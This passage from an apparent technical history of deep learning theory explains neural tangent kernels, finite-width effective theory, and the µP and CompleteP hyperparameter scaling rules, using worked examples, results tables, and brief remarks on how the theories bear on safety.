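In an ordinary network, the slopes change as the weights change, so the kernel changes too, but in a very wide network the kernel hardly changes. For example, a layer might have n neurons, and the network might multiply each neuron's output by a weight of size about 1, add up the results and divide by √n. The slope of the total with respect to each weight is then about 1/√n. If every weight moves by 1/√n in the helpful direction, each contributes 1/n to the total, and all n together change it by 1.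 With 10,000 neurons, each weight needs to move by only about 1%. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random draw of the weights and stays constant during training.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what this means for the weights. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the starting point:

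f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_p (∂f₀(x)/∂θ_p) × (θ_p − θ_p,₀)

Here f₀ is the output before training and θ_p,₀ is the starting value of each parameter. The linearised network is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input x. For squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the Google team proved that, throughout training, the gap between the real network and its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the layer width n grows. Making the layers a hundred times wider therefore cuts the bound on the gap to a tenth.

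The linearised network can be solved with pen and paper. Let r be the error on a single training example, meaning the target minus the output. If the training steps are very small, the error changes at the rate

dr/dt = −ηΘr

and so

r(t) = r(0) × e^(−ηΘt)

The error decays exponentially at a rate set by the kernel. With several examples, Θ becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each example, because a step on one example also affects the others. The combinations of errors given by the matrix's eigenvectors still decay independently, each at a rate of η times its eigenvalue.

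Take two examples, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the other. Their errors obey

dr₁/dt = −η(r₁ + 0.6r₂)

dr₂/dt = −η(0.6r₁ + r₂)

Adding the two equations shows that the average of the errors decays at the rate 1.6η, and subtracting them shows that the difference decays at only 0.4η. The coefficients 1.6 and 0.4 are the eigenvalues. If both outputs start at 0 and the targets are 1 and 0, training proceeds as follows.

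| Training time (ηt) | Average error | Half the difference in error | Output for example 1 (target 1) | Output for example 2 (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

By time 1 the network has removed 80% of the average error but only a third of the difference between the two errors, which takes much longer to remove. The output for the second example was correct at the start but has risen to 0.23, because the kernel treats the two inputs as similar.

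Real data behave the same way, but with a wider range of learning speeds. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest corresponds almost exactly to shifting all the outputs by the same amount, so a wide network learns this shift about 42 times faster than the next pattern. Directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, so the theory also gives a reason to stop training early.

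Wide networks followed these predictions closely. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each, and the average and spread of their outputs matched the formula throughout training. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a residual network with 1,024 channels behaved much like its linearisation. But the match worsened with more training examples unless the network also became wider. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the match could become much worse late in training.

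### The Neural Tangents library

Calculating a kernel for each new network design took experienced researchers weeks or months. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free software library that automated the work. A network is a chain of simple operations, such as multiplying by weights or applying ReLU, and each has a matching operation on the kernel. The user describes a network once, and the library builds both a finite version to train in the usual way and the kernels of the infinite version.

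The library used the kernels to calculate the average prediction and its uncertainty after any amount of training. In one demonstration, the researchers fitted noisy points on a sine curve, and a single calculation for an infinite network closely matched the results of training 100 separate networks of width 2,048. The library could also handle infinitely wide residual networks, estimate kernels by random sampling when no exact formula existed, and compute the linearised version of a finite network. Schoenholz and Novak (2020) wrote in *Fast and Easy Infinitely Wide Networks with Neural Tangents* that five lines of code were enough to build and train a collection of infinite networks.

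The calculations could still be enormous. For some convolutional networks, computing the kernel means comparing each pixel of each image with every pixel in the dataset. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 1,024 pixels, so the resulting table has about 60 million rows and 60 million columns. Google's researchers used around 1,200 hours of graphics-processor time to compute one such table.

### Finite against infinite networks

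With the library, the team could test how well the limit described networks of practical size. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared three designs, mainly on CIFAR-10. One was a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the other two were convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, which differed only in their last step. In the flattened design, the output layer had separate weights for each position in the image. In the averaged design, the network averaged over all positions before the output layer, so the location of an object mattered much less.

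The researchers first trained each finite network under conditions close to those in the theory, with squared loss and a small, constant learning rate. They then added common training methods one at a time and in combination. The table shows the share of test images each version classified correctly. "Tuned" training combines a larger learning rate, early stopping, altered copies of the training images and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

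| Design | Finite, simple training | Infinite, gradient descent (NTK) | Infinite, Bayesian | Finite, tuned | Infinite, Bayesian, with altered images and preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 67.4% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, averaged | 80.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 86.5% | 84.8% |

Under simple training, infinitely wide networks outperformed finite ones for the fully connected and flattened designs. Much of the fully connected kernel's advantage came from averaging predictions over all possible initial weights, whereas a single finite network's predictions depend partly on the random weights it started with. When the team averaged the predictions of 64 finite fully connected networks, accuracy rose to about 58%, almost the same as the kernel's.

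The averaged convolutional design, the closest of the three to the image classifiers that engineers used, performed better at finite width. Tuned finite networks were also ahead in every row. A large learning rate or weight decay takes even a wide network out of the regime where the linear theory holds, and both usually improved accuracy. Weight decay with early stopping raised the finite flattened network's accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, putting it above the kernels.

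A convolutional layer responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears, but in an infinitely wide flattened network this property has no effect on the output. When the team shifted the test images by up to 15 pixels, the wide flattened network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower version, with 128 channels and weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly.

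The comparison also led to a practical improvement, a modest case of the theory influencing training. Weight decay worked better, by up to six percentage points, in networks that used the theorists' way of scaling weights. The team showed how to get a similar benefit in a standard network by multiplying each layer's penalty by the layer's width.

### The missing features

Feature learning is change in a network's internal representations during training. An image classifier might start with random responses to pixels and end with neurons that respond to edges, fur or wheels. In the limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, the response of each hidden neuron changes by a vanishing amount. All the layers still contribute to the output because many tiny changes add up, but no neuron comes to represent anything new. The kernel, which measures how similar inputs are to the network, is fixed before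 training by the network's design and initial variances, and doesn't depend on the training data.

Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, made this objection to infinite Bayesian networks, which cannot learn representations because their kernel is fixed. He noted that they performed much worse than the best finite networks, and used simplified finite networks to show that a flexible kernel helps when the fixed one suits the data badly. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach called the equivalent behaviour under gradient descent "lazy training" and questioned whether it could describe realistic networks.

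The Google theorists knew of the objection from the start. In 2017 they noted that people usually credit the power of neural networks to flexible representations, but their own experiments found no clear advantage from them. Those experiments used only fully connected networks, and the 2020 study weakened the argument by showing what convolutional networks gained outside the kernel regime. In 2019 they answered Chizat and his colleagues by pointing to the close match between real and linearised networks, but conceded that some layers of modern networks might be far from linear. The match is good evidence about the networks they tested, but not about a model whose usefulness depends on what its hidden layers have learned.

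This omission is serious for alignment. The theory could predict how the outputs of an honest and a deceptive model would differ, but if both were infinitely wide and had the same starting weights, an interpretability researcher would find practically the same responses in their individual neurons. The maximal update parameterisation (µP), developed at Microsoft, scales the weights and learning rates so that even an infinitely wide network learns features, which shows that infinite width alone does not cause the problem.

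### What the limit is still good for

Defenders of the kernel limit value it as an exact reference point. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) starts from infinite width and then adds corrections for finite networks, much as physicists solve a simple problem first and add complications afterwards. Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, made a similar case in 2026, comparing settings that theorists can solve completely, such as prediction with a fixed kernel, to the hydrogen atom in physics. They treat lazy training as one extreme and "rich" training, in which features change, as the other. They defend simple cases for what theorists can learn from them, and acknowledge that theory still plays little role in everyday deep learning practice.

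The kernel has also been useful for studying generalisation, the ability to do well on new data. Cao and Gu proved in 2019 that the error of a wide network is at most of the order of

L × √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y / N)

where L is the depth, N is the number of training examples and y is the list of their labels. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) discusses this bound alongside the role of the smallest eigenvalue in setting the speed of training. The expression yᵀΘ⁻¹y is small when the labels follow directions with large eigenvalues. In the two-example case, labels of 1 and 1 give 2/1.6 = 1.25, while labels of 1 and −1 give 2/0.4 = 5, which doubles the bound. Patterns that a wide network learns quickly are also those it can be expected to generalise from. Unlike the classical bound based on the complexity of the network, this one does not grow with the number of parameters in each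 layer.

Theorists were still working on such bounds in 2025, when *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* appeared. The linearised network is also used outside the study of generalisation, for example in methods of data attribution, which trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

The linear theory may suit fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, better than training from scratch. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, a linear approximation around the trained weights could be accurate, and its kernel would reflect the features the model had already learned. This is plausible, but the proofs by Jacot and Lee do not establish it because they assume random initial weights. The Google experiments of 2019 and 2020 also trained networks from scratch. An alignment researcher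 would need to check that the kernel stays nearly constant for the particular model and task before relying on the linear theory.

### Why the team did the work

The theorists mostly presented their work as basic science. The 2019 paper on linearised networks opens with the goal of describing training and generalisation precisely, and its main text does not give safety as a motive. In their announcement of Neural Tangents, Schoenholz and Novak asked why networks with so many parameters generalise well and how a network's design affects its performance. They hoped to "open the black box of deep learning", but did not mention safety.

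Safety did appear among the reasons given in two other papers. In 2017 Lee and colleagues suggested that the uncertainty estimates might help predict failures "in critical applications of deep learning". Lee and colleagues were more explicit in the wider-impact statement at the end of their 2020 comparison of finite and infinite networks. They argued that theory is crucial for predicting when and how networks will fail, and that such failures affect human safety because networks increasingly drive cars and control the electrical grid. They also mentioned racial and gender bias, and expected their paper to help "in a small way" to engineer safer and fairer models.

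This concern is about reliability and fairness, not about whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. It also had little effect on the design of the 2020 experiments, which mainly measured accuracy on small images. The closest they came to a safety test was shifting those images by a few pixels. The uncertainty estimates were the most promising result for safety, but they are hard to apply to large models. The computing needed for exact predictions grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as much data requires about a thousand times as much computing.

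## Effective theory at Meta

Sho Yaida, a physicist at Facebook AI Research, calculated how networks of finite width depart from the infinite-width limit. His method is an effective theory, which keeps only the few quantities that matter at a given scale and adds corrections in order of size. The main term is the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network. The corrections come in powers of 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in each layer, so at a width of 1,000 the first is about a thousandth of the main term and the second about a millionth. Every layer adds to the corrections, and in a deep, narrow network their total can exceed the main term.

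### From one paper to a book

Yaida worked out the first correction in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019). He thanked Yasaman Bahri, one of the Google Brain theorists, for the discussion that "seeded the idea", and Boris Hanin for "persistently preaching about Gaussian processes". Theorists could already calculate finite-width corrections for a few quantities in linear and ReLU networks. Hanin wrote in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) that Yaida was the first to explain systematically how to calculate them for any depth, width and activation function. Hanin had by then worked with Yaida and Roberts, so he was not a neutral judge.

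The 2019 paper covered untrained networks and Bayesian inference. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a manuscript of about 470 pages, extended the method to networks trained by gradient descent. It grew out of a research project with Hanin, and the 2022 Cambridge University Press edition credits him with contributions.

### The first correction

The method assumes Gaussian random weights. In the first layer, each neuron's total is a sum of such weights multiplied by fixed inputs, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. A second-layer neuron receives the outputs of n first-layer neurons, which are themselves random. For any given set of those outputs, and with no biases, the second-layer totals are Gaussian with variance

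Q = (s/n) × [φ(h₁)² + φ(h₂)² + … + φ(h_n)²]

where h₁ to h_n are the first-layer totals, φ is the activation function and s sets the variance of the weights, as in signal propagation theory.

Q is a fixed number in an infinitely wide layer, but in a finite layer it varies between random draws of the weights, typically by a fraction of about 1/√n. Across many draws, the second-layer totals therefore follow a mixture of narrow and broad bell curves, which has more values near zero and more extreme values than a single bell curve with the same variance.

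All the neurons in the second layer also share the same Q. If one of them has a very large total, Q is probably large, and the others are likely to have large totals too. Physicists call this kind of dependence an interaction. The ordinary covariance between two neurons misses it, because their signs are independent and the covariance is zero. The four-point correlation detects it by comparing squares:

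V = E[h_j² h_k²] − E[h_j²] × E[h_k²]

where h_j and h_k are now the totals of two different neurons in the same layer. V equals the variance of Q, so it is zero in an infinitely wide network and of order 1/n in a finite one. It also determines the fourth cumulant of a single neuron's total, which is 3V.

Higher cumulants are of order 1/n² or smaller, so to first order in 1/n Yaida needed only the infinite-width covariance, a small correction to it, and the four-point correlation. He derived equations for computing these in each layer from their values in the layer before. The procedure resembles the renormalisation group, which physicists use to find a system's behaviour at larger scales by averaging out its fine details. In Yaida's equations, successive layers take the place of successive scales.

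### Why depth matters

The calculation is short for a network with a linear activation function at the critical value s = 1. Suppose the expected squared total is 1. Each layer then multiplies Q by the average of n squared Gaussian numbers:

Q_next = Q × (z₁² + … + z_n²)/n

This average has mean 1, so the mean of Q stays at 1. But the mean of its square is 1 + 2/n, so every layer multiplies the mean of Q² by 1 + 2/n. In layer L, the four-point correlation is

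V = (1 + 2/n)^(L−1) − 1 ≈ 2(L − 1)/n

Each layer passes on the deviation it receives and adds about 2/n. For ReLU at its critical value, s = 2, Yaida found that each layer adds 5/n. The deviation after L layers is therefore roughly proportional to the depth-to-width ratio, L/n.

If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/n over the hidden layers replaces L/n, and a single narrow layer can dominate the sum. For example, nine layers of width 1,000 contribute 0.009, while one layer of width 10 contributes 0.1. Hanin and David Rolnick had found the same sum in 2018 and recommended network designs that keep it small.

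A network with five layers of width 500 has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01, and one with 50 layers of width 100 has a ratio of 0.5. The table compares the four-point correlation in the last layer of each network. The first-order figures come from the approximation, and the exact figures come from the full product. For ReLU, 5/n replaces 2/n.

| Four-point correlation | 5 layers of width 500 | 50 layers of width 100 |
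|---|---|---|
| Linear network, first order | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| Linear network, exact | 0.016 | 1.64 |
| ReLU network, first order | 0.040 | 2.45 |
| ReLU network, exact | 0.041 | 9.92 |

The approximation is almost perfect for the wide, shallow network, but for the narrow, deep one it misses 40% of the true value in the linear case and three quarters with ReLU.

The signals differ just as much. In the fifth layer of the first linear network, about two thirds of random draws give an average squared signal between 0.86 and 1.14. In the fiftieth layer of the second, about two thirds fall between 0.22 and 1.65. The typical value there is about 0.6, but a few draws with very large signals keep the mean at 1. Critical initialisation controls only the mean, so an engineer who initialises the second network once can still get a signal that is far too weak or strong.

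Yaida tested the equations on a single handwritten digit from MNIST. He used three-layer networks of widths n, 2n and 1, and recorded their outputs for a million random draws of the weights. The outputs became less Gaussian as the networks narrowed, and the theory predicted this change correctly down to n of about 10 for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU. The match is strong evidence for the first correction in shallow, untrained networks. The test could not show much about deeper networks, where the approximation is less reliable.

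### Where the expansion fails

The order in which a theorist takes the limits matters. If the width grows without bound at a fixed depth, the outputs become Gaussian. If the depth grows without bound at a fixed width, the fourth-order and higher correlations grow exponentially, even at the critical value of s. Roberts and Yaida therefore let depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio. For a linear network the four-point correlation then approaches

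e^(2L/n) − 1

which is close to 2L/n when the ratio is small. The corresponding six-point correlation is about 12(L/n)². For a ratio of 0.01 that is 0.0012, far below the four-point value of 0.02, so it is safe to ignore.

For a ratio of 0.5, the expansion would drop a larger term than the one it keeps. The four-point correlation, which it keeps, is 1.7, while the six-point correlation, which it drops, has an estimate of 3 and a full value of 13.9.

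Roberts and Yaida call a network effectively deep if its ratio of depth to width is small but non-zero, and "overly deep" if the ratio is so large that its behaviour varies wildly from one random initialization to the next. They place the boundary at an optimal ratio, which they estimate with information theory. They show that skip connections raise this ratio, so a residual network can be deeper for its width.

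Finite width also shifts the critical point slightly for some activation functions. For tanh, the best value of s is about 1 + 2/(3n) rather than 1, which gives 1.0067 for a width of 100. Further adjustments follow at order 1/n² and higher. Roberts and Yaida argue that when the depth approaches the width, the necessary adjustments soon become finer than the precision with which computers store the numbers. ReLU avoids the first of these shifts, but its signals still fluctuate from draw to draw.

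### How features change at finite width

Roberts and Yaida describe training by expanding the trained network's output around its starting weights. In the fixed-kernel limit, only the output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights contribute. Working to order 1/n adds only the second and third derivatives, which allow the neural tangent kernel to change during training.

A network with one hidden layer, no activation function and a single input equal to 1 shows how large the change is. Its output is

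f = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_nb_n)/√n

where the a's are the first-layer weights and the b's the second-layer weights. The kernel Θ is the sum of all their squares divided by n. If the weights start with variance 1, Θ starts close to 2. Gradient descent with very small steps changes both f and Θ, but leaves the following combination constant:

Θ² − 4f²/n

If training moves the output from 0 to 1, Θ therefore rises from 2 to √(4 + 4/n). This is an increase of 4.9% at a width of 10 and 0.05% at a width of 1,000. The change approaches zero as the width grows, so the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit.

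In deeper networks the changes accumulate across layers, so feature learning also grows with L/n. In the lecture *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, Yaida calls the kernel "defrosted". The kernel's rate of change is another calculable function. That function changes at a rate that stays fixed at this order, which closes the system of equations. The solution also depends on the training algorithm, whereas at infinite width gradient descent and Newton's method lead to the same trained function.

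Greater depth gives a network more capacity to learn features but makes its starting behaviour less predictable. Roberts and Yaida expect the best ratio of depth to width to balance these two effects.

The expansion is accurate only where both effects are small. It can describe features that shift a little from their random starting point, but not a network whose hidden layers end up bearing no resemblance to it. Roberts was more optimistic in his 2021 essay, where he called the approach "extremely useful for understanding real neural networks in practice".

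Finite width can improve accuracy for other reasons too. In his 2019 paper, Yaida calculated Bayesian predictions for 10,000 handwritten digits with a two-layer network that squares its totals. With few training examples, accuracy peaked at a finite width. He interpreted this as protection against overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data, and wanted much larger experiments to check that interpretation.

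### Scaling rules and transformers

The book's claim that infinitely wide networks cannot learn features does not apply to µP, Greg Yang's rules for scaling weights and learning rates. In *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, Yaida (2022) derived a family of scaling rules from the principles that signals should neither explode nor vanish and that every layer should contribute equally to learning. The family has one adjustable number, p, between 0 and 1. Setting p = 0 gives fixed-kernel scaling, and p = 1 gives µP.

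The one-hidden-layer network shows what the number does. Suppose an engineer divides its output by a further n^(p/2) and multiplies the learning rate by n^p. The output then learns at the same initial speed as before, but the constant combination becomes

Θ² − 4f²/n^(1−p)

where Θ now includes the change in the learning rate. The table shows how much the kernel rises when training again moves the output from 0 to 1.

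| Width | p = 0 | p = ½ | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 14.7% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 1.6% | 41% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 0.16% | 41% |

With p = 1 the change is the same at every width, but at 41% it is no longer a small correction to a fixed kernel. The book's expansion is therefore hardest to apply to the settings that produce the most feature learning.

Yaida's derivation does not identify the best value of p. He left it to experiments to determine which scaling works best for each task, network design and optimiser. Engineers could use the family to carry settings from one width to another, but they would still have to test which scaling to use.

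In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023), Emily Dinan, Yaida and Susan Zhang applied the approach to the transformer, the architecture behind language models. They calculated how signals travel forwards and gradients travel backwards through a randomly initialised transformer, including its skip connections and self-attention. From this they derived recommendations for how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width, and they trained vision and language transformers with the recommended scalings. This brought the theory much closer to the models companies use. But the calculation concerns the start of training, so it does not predict which features a language model will learn.

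Two years later, *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of how to train deep transformers with less computing, cited the transformer paper alongside Google Brain's work on signal propagation. Hanin, one of the people behind the book, co-wrote the study. He was by then working on practical rules for transformers, although with different methods.

### Meta's claims and the practice

Meta AI promised in 2021 that the book would help designers choose the best algorithm and architecture, as well as find good hyperparameters without training runs. Its announcement also said that, for the simplest networks, one could use the theory to write down the function that a fully trained network computes. Some experts the company quoted were more careful. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, wrote that it would be "exciting to see how far these methods go", and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, called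 the theoretical understanding of deep learning "still partial".

The claim about hyperparameters was too strong. Sixteen months later, Yaida left the choice between scaling strategies to experiment. The book offers usable advice on initialisation. It sorts activation functions by their behaviour at the critical point and shows that some, including the sigmoid and softplus functions, have no critical setting. However, engineers had been initialising ReLU networks with critical weights since 2015, and documented cases of companies using the book's equations to choose a network's shape or learning rates are hard to find. The tuning rules that spread among builders of large models came mainly from µP.

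The shape of large language models is consistent with the theory but was not derived from it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288 in 2020, a year before the book appeared. Its depth-to-width ratio was about 0.008, well inside the range where Roberts and Yaida expect their first correction to be accurate. They argue that the approximation should describe most practical networks well because most have small ratios.

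A small L/n does not by itself show that the theory applies to GPT-3, however. The book's detailed results are for fully connected networks, while GPT-3 is a transformer with skip connections, and the numerical factors in front of L/n depend on the design. Yaida's 2019 expansion also keeps the number of outputs fixed as the width grows, and he notes that if the two were comparable, an infinite series of further terms would have to be summed. GPT-3 has about 50,000 outputs, one for each possible word fragment, which is four times its width. Training may also move a large model's weights too far from their random starting values for the expansion around those values to need only three derivatives.

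In their introduction, Roberts and Yaida themselves criticise other theorists for making assumptions so unrealistic that their conclusions have no bearing on networks in ordinary use. They say they concentrate on fully connected networks for teaching purposes, "not due to any technical obstruction", and give directions for extending the method. The transformer paper partly supports them, since it shows that the analysis of initialisation carries over to transformers, but it does not show that the account of training does too.

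The book also gives readers little evidence to settle the dispute. Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas by computer but kept the results in "our own computerized notebooks", arguing that a plot of two matching curves teaches little and that anyone can repeat the test. That is reasonable for a formula about random weights, which a student can check in an afternoon, but less satisfactory for the claim that the theory describes realistic trained networks. For that claim, the most informative result would be the size and depth at which the curves stop matching.

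Neither the book's preface nor Meta's announcement gives safety as an aim. The book's most relevant result for safety may be that deep, narrow networks with the same design, data and critical settings can behave differently from one random draw to the next, so a safety test of one would be a poor guide to another. Roberts and Yaida treated this variation as an obstacle to training. The Alignment Research Center later adopted expansions similar to the book's for safety research.

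## Tuning rules at Microsoft and Cerebras

Greg Yang's work at Microsoft gave engineers a procedure they could use without understanding the theory. They choose the learning rate on a small model, rescale it by a fixed rule, and train the large model once. The rule, called the maximal update parameterisation (µP), came out of Tensor Programs, a series of papers on how neural network computations change as layers widen. Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, later helped extend the rule from wider networks to deeper ones.

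### Powers of width

A Tensor Program is a computation written as a chain of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each number separately. In a wide network, the numbers in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, and Yang's central theorem gives that distribution in terms of the earlier steps in the chain. The method gives the Gaussian process for a network's first forward pass and the neural tangent kernel for its first backward pass. Yang and Hu (2020) wrote out all of training as a Tensor Program in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*.

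They let powers of the width n set the initial size and the learning rate of every layer, and asked which powers are acceptable. With some choices, the signals or outputs grow without limit as n grows. With others, learning is so slow that the network's function never changes. For the remaining choices, everything depends on one exponent, r. Training changes the numbers in the last hidden layer by an amount proportional to

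n^(−r)

If r = 0, as in µP, the change is as large in a very wide network as in a narrow one, so the network learns features. If r is above 0, the change shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider, and the network approaches a fixed-kernel limit. The scaling that Jacot and colleagues studied has r = ½, so a network four times as wide changes half as much. Yang and Hu proved that every stable scaling that learns anything falls into one of these two classes.

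A network with one hidden layer, no activation function and a single input of 1 shows the difference. Its output is

f = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_nb_n

where the a's are the first-layer weights and the b's the second-layer weights. Under standard scaling, the a's start with a size of about 1 and the b's with about 1/√n, and both have the same learning rate. Suppose the learning rate times the error is 0.1. One step of gradient descent then adds 0.1a to each b, which raises the output by 0.1 × (a₁² + … + a_n²), or about 0.1n. Fixed-kernel scaling prevents this by dividing the learning rate of the b's by n. µP does the same, but it also starts the b's at about 1/n and multiplies the learning rate of the a's by n.

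| Scaling | Rise in output, width 256 | Rise in output, width 4,096 | Typical change in a hidden neuron, width 256 | Typical change in a hidden neuron, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7 | 409.7 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Fixed-kernel | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| µP | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fixed-kernel and µP networks improve their outputs equally fast, but only µP keeps the hidden neurons changing as the network widens. Dividing the standard learning rate by n for every layer would also stop the explosion, but Yang and Hu show that this also leads to a fixed kernel. Every member of Yaida's family of scaling rules except µP leads to a fixed kernel too.

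The distinction matters for language models because developers pretrain them on general text and adapt them later. Yang and Hu proved that in the fixed-kernel limit, pretraining a network and then replacing its last layer for a new task works no better than starting from random weights. They also calculated the infinite-width µP limit for Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers. The µP limit separated American cities from states, while the fixed-kernel limit left them in essentially random positions. The µP limit also outperformed finite-width networks.

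Their classification covers fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions, trained by gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with their width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended it to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

### The rules for Adam

Language model developers mostly use Adam, an adaptive optimiser, or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however wide the network is.

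The rule for hidden layers depends on whether the terms in a neuron's sum cancel or reinforce one another. Random initial weights largely cancel, so a neuron with n inputs can start with weights of size 1/√n. Changes made in training depend on the data and tend to reinforce one another, so they must be of size 1/n. The learning rate must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives the full set of rules.

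| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, µP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hidden weights | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n | Fixed | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output weights | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n² | Fixed | Proportional to 1/n |

µP also requires a change to self-attention in transformers. Self-attention compares words by multiplying the matching entries of a query and a key, each a list of d numbers, and adding up the products. Engineers normally divide the sum by √d, which is right when the query and key are uncorrelated. µP divides by d because training makes them correlated.

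Suppose an engineer finds that a learning rate of 0.006 works best at width 256 and wants to train a model of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. The input weights and biases keep the rate of 0.006. The hidden and output weights get

0.006 / 16 = 0.000375

The initial standard deviation of the hidden weights falls by a factor of √16 = 4, and that of the output weights by a factor of 16. In the small model, 256 weight changes of 0.006 that all push the same way move a neuron's total by about 1.5 (for inputs of size 1). At the new rate, 4,096 changes of 0.000375 also move it by about 1.5. At the old rate, the total would have moved by nearly 25.

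Lowering the learning rate for the whole model prevents the outputs from exploding, but it also makes the word representations in the input layer learn too slowly. In *Tensor Programs V*, a µP transformer of width 8,192 therefore outperformed a standard one even after the researchers had tuned the standard model's learning rate directly.

### The GPT-3 experiment

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the method on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The ten researchers were split evenly between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's announcement, *µTransfer*, explains that the largest models were likely to gain most because they were too expensive to tune directly.

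The target model had 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and 6.7 billion parameters. The small model kept the depth but had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. The team trained the small model 467 times with randomly chosen settings: 350 times on 4 billion tokens (word fragments) and 117 times on 16 billion. About a fifth of these runs failed because training diverged. The team then copied the best settings to the large model and trained it on 300 billion tokens.

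The computing needed to train a transformer is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so the search cost

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

of the final training run, which the paper rounds to 7%. The table compares the result with the published GPT-3 models and with a 6.7-billion-parameter model that the team retrained using the original settings. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA for its last word.

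| Measure | 6.7 billion, µP | 6.7 billion, retrained | 6.7 billion, published | 13 billion, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 | not given | not given |
| HellaSwag, no worked examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no worked examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several worked examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

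Across the full set of tests, the µP model performed about as well as the published model with twice as many parameters. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of µP. The team discovered only after the experiments that the µP model used a different form of attention from both the published models and the retrained one. Training at the usual 16-bit precision kept failing, so they switched the µP model to 32-bit numbers. The µP model also followed a different schedule for lowering the learning rate.

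Smaller experiments in the same paper give cleaner comparisons. On a German-to-English translation task, the researchers gave two tuning methods the same computing budget and repeated each search 25 times. The first method ran five trials on the full model, which had 40 million parameters, and reached a median score of 35.00 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The second ran 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide, used µP to transfer the settings to the full model, and reached 35.33. When the researchers copied the small model's settings without µP, training diverged. The gain from µP transfer is small, but the method was also more dependable, since a quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less.

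### From width to depth

µP does not say how settings should change as a network gets deeper, and the best initial scale in the Microsoft experiments shifted with depth. CompleteP, introduced in *Don't be lazy*, adds a rule for depth. Four of the paper's nine researchers, including Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness, worked at Cerebras, and all the experiments ran on its machines. The other five, including Hanin, were academics.

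The method multiplies the output of each residual block by a power of the number of blocks, L:

x_next = x + L^(−α) F(x)

At the start of training, the blocks' contributions are roughly independent. Each has a variance of about L^(−2α), so their sum has a variance of about L^(1−2α), which stays bounded as L grows only if α is at least ½. During training, the changes in the blocks reinforce one another, so each block's change should alter the signal by about 1/L.

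Both α = ½ and α = 1 can meet these conditions. Yang and three co-authors had argued in 2023 that α = ½ worked best in practice and that no value allowed true transfer across depth. *Don't be lazy* reaches the opposite conclusion, and a block that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why. If training changes the weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂, their product changes by

w₂Δ₁ + w₁Δ₂ + Δ₁Δ₂

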